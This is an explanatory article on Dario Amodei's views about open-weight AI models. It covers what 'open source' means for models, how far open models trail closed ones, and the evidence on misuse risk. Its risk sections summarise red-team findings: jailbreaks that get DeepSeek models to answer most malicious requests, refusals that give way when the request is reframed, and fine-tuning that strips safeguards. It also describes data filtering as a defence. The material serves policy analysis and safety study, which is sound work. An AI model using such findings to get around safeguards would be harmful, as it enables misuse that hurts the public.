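# Dario Amodei's views on open-weight AI models

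## What are open-weight models, and when has Amodei spoken about them?

Dario Amodei is a co-founder and the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Since 2023 he has spoken publicly about open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, run and modify. He considers "open source" a misleading name for them and has called the subject a "red herring". He also argues that openness matters far less to competition than a model's quality, and that publishing a sufficiently dangerous model is risky because nobody can take it back.

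These views became politically contentious in July 2026, after a strong Chinese open-weight model appeared and the Trump administration considered action against such models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict them. Anthropic did not sign, and Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that critics accused it of using safety concerns to defend its business. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban.

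### Weights, inference, fine-tuning and distillation

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time, using a large amount of text, until the model predicts text well. Later rounds of training turn it into a usable assistant or improve its reasoning. The weights determine how the model behaves, so anyone who has a copy of them can run the model with suitable computers and standard software.

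Inference means running a finished model to produce an answer. The computer turns the user's words into numbers, uses the weights to calculate one fragment of text, then repeats the calculation for the next fragment. Every answer takes computing power, so running a model costs money even if it was free to download.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on its own contracts so that the model drafts in the firm's style. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so anyone who wants to do it freely needs a copy of them.

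Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains the new model on the answers. The new model picks up part of the stronger model's ability with much less computing power than training from scratch would take. Distillation needs only the answers, so keeping a model's weights private does not prevent it. Developers routinely use the technique on their own models. The dispute is about companies that use it on a competitor's models at industrial scale and without permission.

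### What users can do with each kind of model

The word "open" covers two kinds of release. Some developers publish the weights and little else. A few also publish the training code and data, which outsiders need in order to see how the model was made or try to reproduce it.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | On servers the developer controls | On the user's machines, or with any company that hosts it | As for open-weight |
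| Fine-tuning | Only where the developer offers it | Yes, within the licence | Yes, within the licence |
| Examining the weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Examining or repeating the training | No | No | Yes, with enough computing power |
| Privacy of what users type | The data goes to the provider | The data can stay in-house | As for open-weight |
| Changes and withdrawal | The developer can do either at any time | Existing copies stay as they are | As for open-weight |

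In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists the practical benefits of open-weight models. Users can host a model privately, adapt it to a particular task, and build on a version that no provider will alter or discontinue. Researchers can do safety work that requires access to the weights. But a company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix a safeguard when someone gets around it, and withdraw the model. Once it releases the weights, it can do none of this for copies that other people hold.

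In practice the freedom has limits. Licences can restrict commercial use. The largest models also need far more memory than an ordinary computer has, so many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, much as they would use a closed model, but with a choice of hosts.

Fully open models are uncommon. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Mozilla also checked sixteen notable "open" releases and found that none included the training data information required by the standard definition of open source AI. Nearly all of the argument about Amodei's views concerns these less open models.

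### What Anthropic sells

Anthropic started in 2021 and keeps the weights of its Claude models to itself. Customers pay to use the models, either in Anthropic's own applications or through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. According to a profile in Big Technology, a technology newsletter, Amodei's biggest bet is on the underlying technology, while OpenAI relies more on applications such as ChatGPT. In July 2025, Amodei confirmed that most of Anthropic's revenue, which he put at about $4.5 billion a year, came through the API (The Singju Post, 2025). Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that by August 2026 the company was on course for $65 billion.

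A free model that does the same work as Claude is an obvious threat to Anthropic's business. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding and agent tasks (jobs a model carries out over many steps on its own) that have driven Anthropic's growth. Amodei has acknowledged that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would shield American AI companies from competition, but he wrote that this "has never been my goal". His commercial interest is a good reason to test his arguments against evidence from people who do not share it, though it does not make the arguments wrong.

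### DeepSeek's R1

Two Chinese releases prompted most of what Amodei has said about open-weight models. One was R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, so it works through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model four months earlier with o1-preview, and R1 was the first really capable version with open weights, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

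Estimates of how good R1 was differ with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes it as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Neither R1 nor the improved version that DeepSeek released in May 2025 caught up with the closed reasoning models on the machine-learning tasks. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. Epoch AI classes the May 2025 version as open weights with unrestricted use.

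R1's low cost caused much of the excitement. Amodei thought the public had misread it, and said so in an essay, "On DeepSeek and Export Controls". He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that the cost of reaching a given level of ability had already been falling roughly fourfold each year, and that R1 fit that trend. He did consider it new that a Chinese company had joined the three to five American companies able to build models at or near the frontier.

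### Moonshot's Kimi K3

Kimi K3 came much closer to Anthropic's products. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, launched it as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights on 27 July. Until then, as Axios noted in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), nobody outside the company could inspect, modify or run the model independently, so the first alarm was about a model that was not yet open.

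Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 took first place in a public ranking of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The article adds that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the same evaluator's broader text ranking, at a 40% lower price. The headline overstates these results. Moonshot's own technical report put K3 slightly behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, and K3 ranked fourth in the world on one widely used index of general ability.

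In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion weights and is a 1.56-terabyte download. Seven hosting companies were already offering it, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Its licence is more restrictive than R1's. A business that sells access to models and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over any twelve months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot calls the model "open weight" in its materials, not "open source".

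### How far behind are open-weight models now?

The newest estimate, dated 3 December 2026, puts the best open-weight model about three months behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that places models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he calculated the lag at release, which is the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open-weight model's weights came out.

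| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November, is the current leading open-weight model. It scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December only because 29 days had passed since its release. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

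The lag falls from R1 to K3 to K3.1 Pro, but the other two rows do not fit a steady decline. Neither does Epoch AI's own index, which gave an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, adds that "the months are denser now". When the frontier moves faster, a lag of the same length means a larger difference in ability. His guess for K3 was six months, about twice Raschka's figure.

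The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which bears more directly on Amodei's concerns than an average over all tasks. AISI found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model six to seven months back on Epoch AI's cyber index. K3 shows the difference between general and cyber ability. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The previous open-weight leader had reached step 11.

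CAISI has also published a general estimate, which puts open-weight models further behind than Raschka's or Epoch AI's does. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The estimates differ partly because they cover different models and partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* argues that the gap is larger on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen, and probably larger still in real work. AISI's results err towards overstating the gap, since AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

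Three months therefore looks like a reasonable estimate of the gap in general ability on public tests, and perhaps a lower bound for the gap in practical usefulness. The best recent estimate for cyber skills is six to seven months, though it predates Kimi K3.1 Pro. All of these estimates compare publicly available models. Raschka points out that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the gap to the strongest models is larger.

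### Amodei's main statements

- 25 July 2023: testimony to a Senate subcommittee, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).
- February 2025: the ChinaTalk interview with Jordan Schneider, shortly after the release of R1.
- 30 July 2025: an interview with Alex Kantrowitz on the Big Technology podcast, the source of the "red herring" remark that Fortune (2025) reported.
- 26 January 2026: *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of some 20,000 words on the risks of powerful AI.
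- June 2026: *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on regulation that does not mention open-weight models by name.
- 27 July 2026: a post on Anthropic's website setting out the company's position on open-weight models.
- 15 August 2026: a long post on X about regulation and public trust, which Ma (2026) covered in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*.

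## Why does Amodei call "open source" a misleading term for AI?

Amodei makes two claims that reports of his interviews often conflate. He thinks "open source" is the wrong name for a released model because the model has no source code in the way a program does. He also thinks it makes little difference to Anthropic's business whether a competitor's model has open weights. The first claim could be right and the second wrong, and they need different evidence.

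### From "misnomer" to "a bunch of numbers"

In 2023, Amodei objected to the term because of who was developing the models, not because of their code. At a Senate hearing that July, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the witnesses about the risks of open models and gave Meta's LLaMA as an example. Amodei replied that open source is "a little bit of a misnomer here", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. He said the term normally refers to small developers who improve their work quickly, and he approved of that. But he was worried about large companies that spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then release it.

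On that reasoning, a small laboratory's model could still be open source in the ordinary sense, but his 2025 argument covers every model, whoever made it. In February he told ChinaTalk that with a model "there isn't source code, there's just a bunch of numbers". In July he added two reasons, according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025). He said that people can read a program's source code, but "we can't see inside the model". He also said that many people's contributions to software add up, which "doesn't quite work in the same way" for AI.

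Model weights do differ from source code. People write source code as instructions, so a programmer who finds a mistake can correct the line, predict roughly what the correction will do, and send it to the project's maintainers, who combine it with everyone else's corrections. Weights are billions of unlabelled numbers that nobody wrote, and a person cannot repair a wrong answer by editing one of them. If one team fine-tunes a model for law and another fine-tunes it for medicine, there is no dependable way to combine the improvements. Merging is sometimes possible. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes merging two parallel training runs of one model, but the same team did both runs, whereas open-source projects can combine corrections from strangers.

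### What would count as source code?

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, agrees with part of this. In the questions and answers published with *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, it contrasts a language model with the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. People wrote the kernel and can read it and reliably rebuild it, but even a language model's creators find its training hard to repeat.

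The organisation did not conclude that the term is useless for AI. It asked what someone would need in order to study and modify a model, and settled on three things:

- the weights
- the complete code used to train and run the model
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

The terms must also let anyone use, study, modify and share the model for any purpose. Publishing only the weights is not enough, because the Open Source Initiative also requires the code behind them and information about the training data. When volunteers tested the definition, five models or model families passed, including OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI and Google's T5. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because of missing components, their licence terms, or both.

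The open-source movement largely agrees with Amodei about the name. So does the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* compares an open-weight release to a cake without the recipe. Buyers can add icing, but they cannot change the ingredients. A developer who suspects that Reddit posts make a model less safe cannot remove them from the training data and start again. A scientist cannot check whether the answers to a test were in the training data. But Marcus considers Olmo and Nvidia's Nemotron truly open. Amodei's statement that "there isn't source code" therefore describes most releases fairly, but it understates what AI developers are able to publish.

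In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that even the Open Source Initiative's standard is too weak. He considers the training data to be the source code, because it is how a model "gets programmed", and the definition lets developers keep data secret. The organisation replies that a stricter rule would exclude fields such as medicine, where the law often forbids sharing the data, and that people who modify a finished model do not always return to its training data. If Schneier is right, AI does have source code and most companies choose not to release it, which would be more awkward for Amodei than his own conclusion.

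Olmo 3 shows how much a developer can release. Ettinger and colleagues published the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage of training, for models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. They estimated that the larger one cost about $2.75 million, far below the sums Amodei mentioned in 2023. Its improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 78.1 on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 70.9 for Qwen 3, an open-weight model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba. On a test of graduate-level science, Olmo 3.1 Think scored 57.5 and Qwen 3 scored 67.3.

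Other fully open models have followed. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes one trained on AMD chips, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss one. These models are small by current standards. Kimi K3 has almost ninety times as many weights as the larger Olmo 3 model.

Publishing everything about a model does not make it readable. Someone with all of Olmo's data and code can usefully trace a piece of its reasoning back to text it learned from, but cannot work out its rules by reading the weights. Amodei's argument combines a complaint about unpublished materials with one about opacity. Developers could fix the first problem but cannot yet fix the second, which also applies to Claude.

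### What people build on released weights

Contributions to AI do add up to some extent, as people routinely build on one another's models. The French company Mistral released a model with 7 billion weights, and a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, trained it further into an assistant called Zephyr. The Allen Institute for AI turned Meta's Llama 3.1 into Tülu 3. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of post-training, uses both families, including intermediate versions. In these cases, each group starts from the last group's result, whereas in software many people can also improve the same version at once.

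The missing ingredients do limit this work. The Open Source Initiative writes that open weights restrict outsiders to "superficial fine-tuning rather than in-depth improvements". Undisclosed training data also causes a more specific problem in research on reinforcement learning, which here means training a model by rewarding correct answers. Ettinger and colleagues report that the leading open work in this area starts from open-weight models whose earlier training data is secret. If that data contained the test questions, a model can improve as much from meaningless rewards as from correct ones, and researchers may credit a method that did nothing. Ettinger's team released Olmo 3's data partly so that others could rule this out.

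Some researchers therefore reject such models as a base. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), an effort to build a fully open search agent, does not count DR Tulu as fully open. DR Tulu's developers published their own data and code but started from an open-weight model with undisclosed training data.

Research on how models work internally needs at least the weights, because an ordinary hosted service returns only answers. It may also need copies of the model saved during training. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses ten such copies of OLMo 2 to examine how the match between the model's internal activity and human brain activity changes as the model learns language. Such a study would be impossible if the developer published only the final weights.

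In July 2025 Amodei said Anthropic was looking at ways to let customers examine a model's internal activity through a hosted service. This could replace some uses of open weights, but researchers would depend on what the company chose to show them. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the researcher Yoav Artzi calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including his own.

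### Why he calls openness a "red herring"

Amodei made the business claim in the Big Technology interview, when Alex Kantrowitz asked whether open models might become good enough for customers to replace Anthropic's models with them. Amodei said that when a new model appears, he asks only whether it is better than Anthropic's "at the things that matter". Fortune reported that he based the "red herring" remark on the opacity of models, but in the transcript he also gives commercial reasons: customers want the better model, somebody has to host an open model, large models are hard to run, and cloud services increasingly offer fine-tuning, one of the main reasons for wanting the weights.

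He had been more careful when speaking to ChinaTalk five months earlier. He estimated that a model's strength accounts for "about 80 to 90%" of how much it has mattered as a competitor. He had seen no evidence that customers prefer a model because its weights are open, apart from a little convenience. He said the availability of weights was "mostly" a red herring.

He gave no data or method for the estimate, so it is best read as an executive's impression of the competitors he had noticed. Anthropic would be less likely to notice a bank that never considered Claude because its data had to stay on its own premises. The estimate also dates from early 2025. When open models are far behind, most customers choose the stronger model whatever else they care about. When the gap is around three months, more customers can find an open model that is good enough, and they can then choose based on price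 or control.

Amodei also told ChinaTalk that companies that start with open weights often stop releasing them once they need to make a profit. Nvidia has less reason to stop. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes argues that Nvidia can offer powerful open models cheaply because its main goal is to sell chips.

### What it costs to run a free model

Kantrowitz objected that an open model is free and cheap to run. "It's not free," Amodei answered. "You have to run it on inference." DeepSeek's R1, for example, has 671 billion weights, which fill 671 gigabytes (GB) at one byte each. The data-centre chips common when R1 came out hold 80 GB each, so a company needs at least nine just to hold the weights, plus more memory for users' conversations.

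Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of one such chip at $2 an hour. At that rate, nine chips cost $18 an hour, or about $158,000 a year, even if they sit idle most of the night. A firm with a few hundred questions a day would do better to pay a hosting company, which can spread the cost over many customers.

The sums come out very differently for other models:

| Model | Weights | Bytes per weight | Memory for the weights | 80 GB chips needed |
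|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 2 | 14 GB | 1 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 2 | 64 GB | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1 | 671 GB | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | about 0.56 | 1,560 GB | 20 |

The smallest of these runs on a good laptop. Many business tasks, such as sorting emails or pulling names out of forms, do not need a frontier model, so the hosting argument is weak for those tasks.

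Amodei's argument also leaves out competition among hosts. He is right that whoever serves a model takes a margin, but any company can host an open model under the terms of its licence, and a host that charges too much can lose customers to another host selling the same model. Hosts also have no training costs to recover. So far, Kimi K3 is weak evidence that this competition lowers prices, since most of its hosts were charging the same price as Moonshot, perhaps partly because of the model's restrictive licence.

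Finally, some customers want full control of their data and model, which a cloud service cannot give them. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes two events that worried developers in 2026. Anthropic introduced mandatory 30-day retention of data from the use of Claude Fable 5. It then temporarily switched the model off for all users because of American export restrictions. Neither event could have affected a model already running on a customer's own servers.

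Amodei extends the hosting argument to political power. In the ChinaTalk interview, he doubted that a flash drive with some weights on it would help a citizen resist an autocracy, because the state would have far more computing power. In his August 2026 post on X, as archived by The Code, he grants that open weights "do help some" against the concentration of power, but he thinks they mainly shift power towards whoever has the most chips. The argument is persuasive for a model the size of K3, but less so for one that fits on a laptop.

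### Adoption and prices in 2026

Anthropic's own growth is the best evidence for the red-herring claim. By Kahn's figure for August 2026, its annual revenue had grown about fourteenfold in just over a year, while open-weight models were improving quickly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which discusses the company's filing before its stock-market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) notes a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Growth slowed in the third quarter, when K3 appeared, but he thought it was probably recovering. But the whole market was expanding, so these figures cannot show how much more Anthropic would have earned without open competitors.

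Some customers were looking at alternatives. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, described the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models as "existential and, frankly, escalating". He added that some open models "are as good without the price tag". The investor site FXEmpire reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, sells for a fraction of the price of leading American models, and K3 also cost less than Claude Opus 4.8. But neither Rogers's opinion nor these prices show how much work has moved to open models.

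Analysts at the research firm PitchBook doubt that much of it will. In *Anthropic* (2026), they argue that open-weight models narrow the gap on benchmarks but don't match Anthropic's support or its place inside customers' software systems. By their figures, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had 54% of the business coding market. Their argument supports Amodei's conclusion but undermines his reasoning, because customers who stay to avoid the trouble of switching are not staying for the strongest model.

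Rolfes expects that cheap open models from Nvidia could put pressure on Anthropic's prices. If so, openness would matter even if nearly everyone kept using Claude.

Amodei has since softened his position. In July 2025 he said of open weights that "it actually doesn't matter either way". In his July 2026 post for Anthropic, he agreed that they expand access to AI, strengthen competition "at least for some use cases" and give customers greater control. He also wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities cost nothing "besides the compute needed to run them", close to what Kantrowitz had put to him a year earlier. The red-herring claim remains plausible for the hardest work, where customers will pay a premium for the best model, but it is much weaker for routine tasks and for customers who need to keep their data in-house.

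## Why does Amodei think releasing weights can be dangerous, and what does the evidence show?

Amodei argues that a model that can help someone do serious harm is more dangerous with open weights than behind a hosted service. A developer that hosts its model can monitor use, change the model and revoke access if someone starts misusing it, but it permanently gives up that control if it releases the weights. He made this argument at the Senate hearing in July 2023 and repeated it more briefly in his July 2026 post for Anthropic.

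Amodei has never applied this concern to every model. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he accepted small and medium-sized open models, and thought that even the largest ones released by then carried fairly limited risks. He called the continued release of larger and larger models over the following two or three years "a very dangerous path." Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who testified beside him, suggested that governments could stop further releases of large models, but Amodei did not ask for that.

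In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk that even for security the difference between open and closed models was "for some intents and purposes, overblown", because a model's power matters most. He would worry about China getting a powerful model whether it stole or downloaded it, but not about it getting a weak one. His 2026 post ranks misuse second among his concerns, after the possibility that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful models. He considers open weights irrelevant to that first concern.

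Few people dispute that publishing weights is irreversible. AISI, which has no models to sell, also writes that releasing a dangerously capable model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Hosting companies keep some control, since most people will run a model as large as Kimi K3 on someone else's chips. But nobody can make every host monitor for misuse, and a determined group can rent chips and run the model itself. The disagreement is about whether today's open-weight models can do serious harm, and how much misuse a host's control prevents.

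### The DeepSeek bioweapons test

Amodei gave his best-known example in the ChinaTalk interview. Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about bioweapons that isn't on Google or easy to find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did worse than basically any other model Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He did not think the models of the time were "literally dangerous in this way", but said they might be later that year or the next.

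Amodei did not say which DeepSeek model Anthropic tested, how it asked the questions, or what any model scored. Outsiders therefore cannot check the comparison or tell whether DeepSeek's answers were correct.

A refusal test counts how often a model agrees to answer, while a capability test checks whether the answers are right and would help someone. A model that readily gives useless instructions can do badly on a refusal test and still be harmless, and a model that refuses everything may still be very capable. "No blocks" was a finding about refusals, and Amodei's reassurance was a judgement about capability, so the two are consistent.

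Later government tests support what he said about refusals. In September 2025 CAISI reported that the most secure of three DeepSeek models responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, compared with 8% for American reference models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI scored the biology answers for "compliance and detail, not accuracy", so the test doesn't show whether they would have worked.

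The same assessment shows how much refusals depend on wording. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building an attack on a known software flaw without openly malicious framing.

Refusals also give less protection in an open-weight model, because people who have the weights can remove them. If DeepSeek had trained its model to refuse, the public would have had some protection from casual misuse, but the refusals would have done little to stop a capable group that had downloaded the model. The test is better evidence of how careful DeepSeek was than of how dangerous open weights are.

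### Was the 2023 forecast of biological risk right?

Amodei told the senators that Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study the misuse of biology. Some steps in making a bioweapon require specialised expertise, and the AI tools of 2023 could fill in a few of them, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that in two to three years AI tools could fill in all of them, which would let many more people carry out large-scale attacks. At the end of the hearing he told Congress to aim for 2025 or 2026.

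The leading laboratories did become worried on roughly that schedule. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) collects three of their statements from that year. Google DeepMind wrote that versions of Gemini due in the next few months could reach the company's critical level for helping novices do harm. Anthropic turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

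These statements support Amodei's timing, but one of them comes from his own company. All three are also precautionary, since the developers could not rule out the danger but had not shown that it was real. In July 2026, Amodei himself still wrote that sufficiently capable models "may be able to" weaponise viruses quickly.

There is even less public evidence on whether open-weight models give accurate help with weapons. CAISI's main published results for DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models don't measure this. They cover general science and, for GLM, willingness to answer sensitive questions. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from November 2025, it scored 83.8% on a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 scored 78.8%. These scores suggest that Anthropic's reason for caution about Opus 4 applied within about six months to an open-weight model without the protections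 Anthropic had added, though they don't show that Kimi knew as much about pathogens.

So Amodei was right that developers would have to take the risk seriously by 2025, but no one has proven that AI can yet supply every missing step.

### What government testers found on cyberattacks

The evidence on cyberattacks is much better. CAISI and AISI have tested each leading Chinese open-weight model within weeks or months of its release, and both have compared it with closed models on the same tasks. For instance, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 285 difficult hacking challenges and later gave GLM-5.2 the same ones.

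| Date of test or report | Tester | Open-weight model | Test | Result | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Hacking exercises | 40% | 74% |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 285 hacking challenges | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 71% |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | The same 285 challenges | 39% | 71% |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Taking full control through 41 browser flaws | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

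AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in two ways. One test was a set of 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The other test was the simulated attack on a company network that AISI and CAISI later used for Kimi K3, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times on it, at a cost per run of about $85 for Claude Opus, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could afford many failed runs at that price.

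Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, and the testers concluded that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once someone had given it a way in. The simulation was easier than a real network because nobody was defending it, setting off an alarm had no consequences, and its builders had deliberately left a path through it.

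Based on these results, K3 could probably help a criminal attack a badly protected business, but in this test it could not produce the most serious kind of browser attack, which the strongest closed models produced about half the time.

### How much risk does a release add?

An open-weight model may be able to do harm without adding much to the harm people could already do. The added risk is called marginal risk, and it is the fairest measure of how dangerous a release is. Anthropic used the same idea when it tested DeepSeek, asking only for information that is hard to find with a search engine.

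By this measure, the case against releasing K3 is stronger than the test results alone suggest. UK AISI and CAISI note that four publicly available closed models had already completed the simulated attack. But the testers had switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, and the public gets those models with the safeguards on. An attacker would therefore be choosing between K3 and a stronger model that may refuse their requests, or whose developer may report or ban them.

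The choice of earlier model to compare K3 with also matters. K3 was a modest step up from GLM-5.2, scoring 32% against 24% for progress on the 41 browser flaws. But if each release is judged only by whether it is a modest step beyond the last, none will ever look dangerous, however large the total gain. Chinese open-weight models' scores on one set of CAISI hacking exercises more than doubled in the ten months between the release of DeepSeek's original R1, which scored 17%, and that of Kimi K2 Thinking.

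A related objection is that hosted models aren't safe either. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for producing jailbreaks that work even against the best-defended systems. Thieves can also steal a closed model's weights, leaving its developer with no more control over them than if it had published them. Amodei told ChinaTalk that protecting the strongest models from foreign governments for two years would be "quite challenging".

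This objection is a strong one against anyone who assumes a closed model is contained, but it doesn't make open and closed release equivalent. A host that discovers a new jailbreak can fix it for every user and ban the people who used it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes two years of testing in which safeguards improved. The value of hosting depends on how much serious misuse it catches. Amodei gave no figures for that in his testimony or his 2026 post, and they would help his case more than restating the principle.

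### Do open weights help attackers or defenders more?

By Amodei's account, the companies that signed the July 2026 letter wrote that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, and that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. He replied that the opposite seemed "at least as likely".

His example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while protecting people against it would take years even if everything went well. He pointed to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce Covid-19 vaccines. Defenders would still be slower if they had the same model, because even if it designed a vaccine in a day, somebody would have to test it, manufacture it and get it to billions of people.

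The example is plausible, but it makes the attack look easier than it is, because the attacker also has to do difficult laboratory work. In 2023 Amodei himself named specialised expertise as one of the things that keep people safe. He wants rigorous pre-release testing to settle such questions. Testing can show how much a model helps an attacker, but is much less suited to showing how fast a country could vaccinate its population.

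Defenders are better placed in cybersecurity, because a company can distribute a software fix far faster than a government can distribute a vaccine. They can also run an open-weight model on confidential code without sending the code to anyone. But AISI's account of how defenders benefit relies on closed models coming first, so that defenders can use the strongest ones to find and repair weaknesses before equally capable open-weight models arrive without the same safeguards. AISI measured this gap at four to seven months, which it considered a short time to prepare, and many organisations are slow to install available fixes.

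The letter's argument about developing safeguards is stronger, since some of AISI's own safety research depends on access to weights. Amodei objected to the claim that open weights "necessarily" make this work easier. His objection is fair, because researchers can learn a lot from models well below the frontier. But some of the most promising safeguards for open-weight models have come from researchers who trained their own models and published the weights.

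### Can developers make released models safer?

At the 2023 hearing, Amodei said there might be ways to release models so that their guardrails are harder to get around, and he urged the senators to challenge supporters of openness to find them. Further training can remove the usual guardrails, because teaching a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can consistently undo existing protections.

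The team tried to keep the knowledge out from the start by filtering the training data. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. The stricter version of the filter deleted every document flagged by a list of keywords, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and put the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

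The researchers then tried to teach the missing material back to the filtered models. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (fragments of text), more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. The researchers saw no loss of ability in other subjects.

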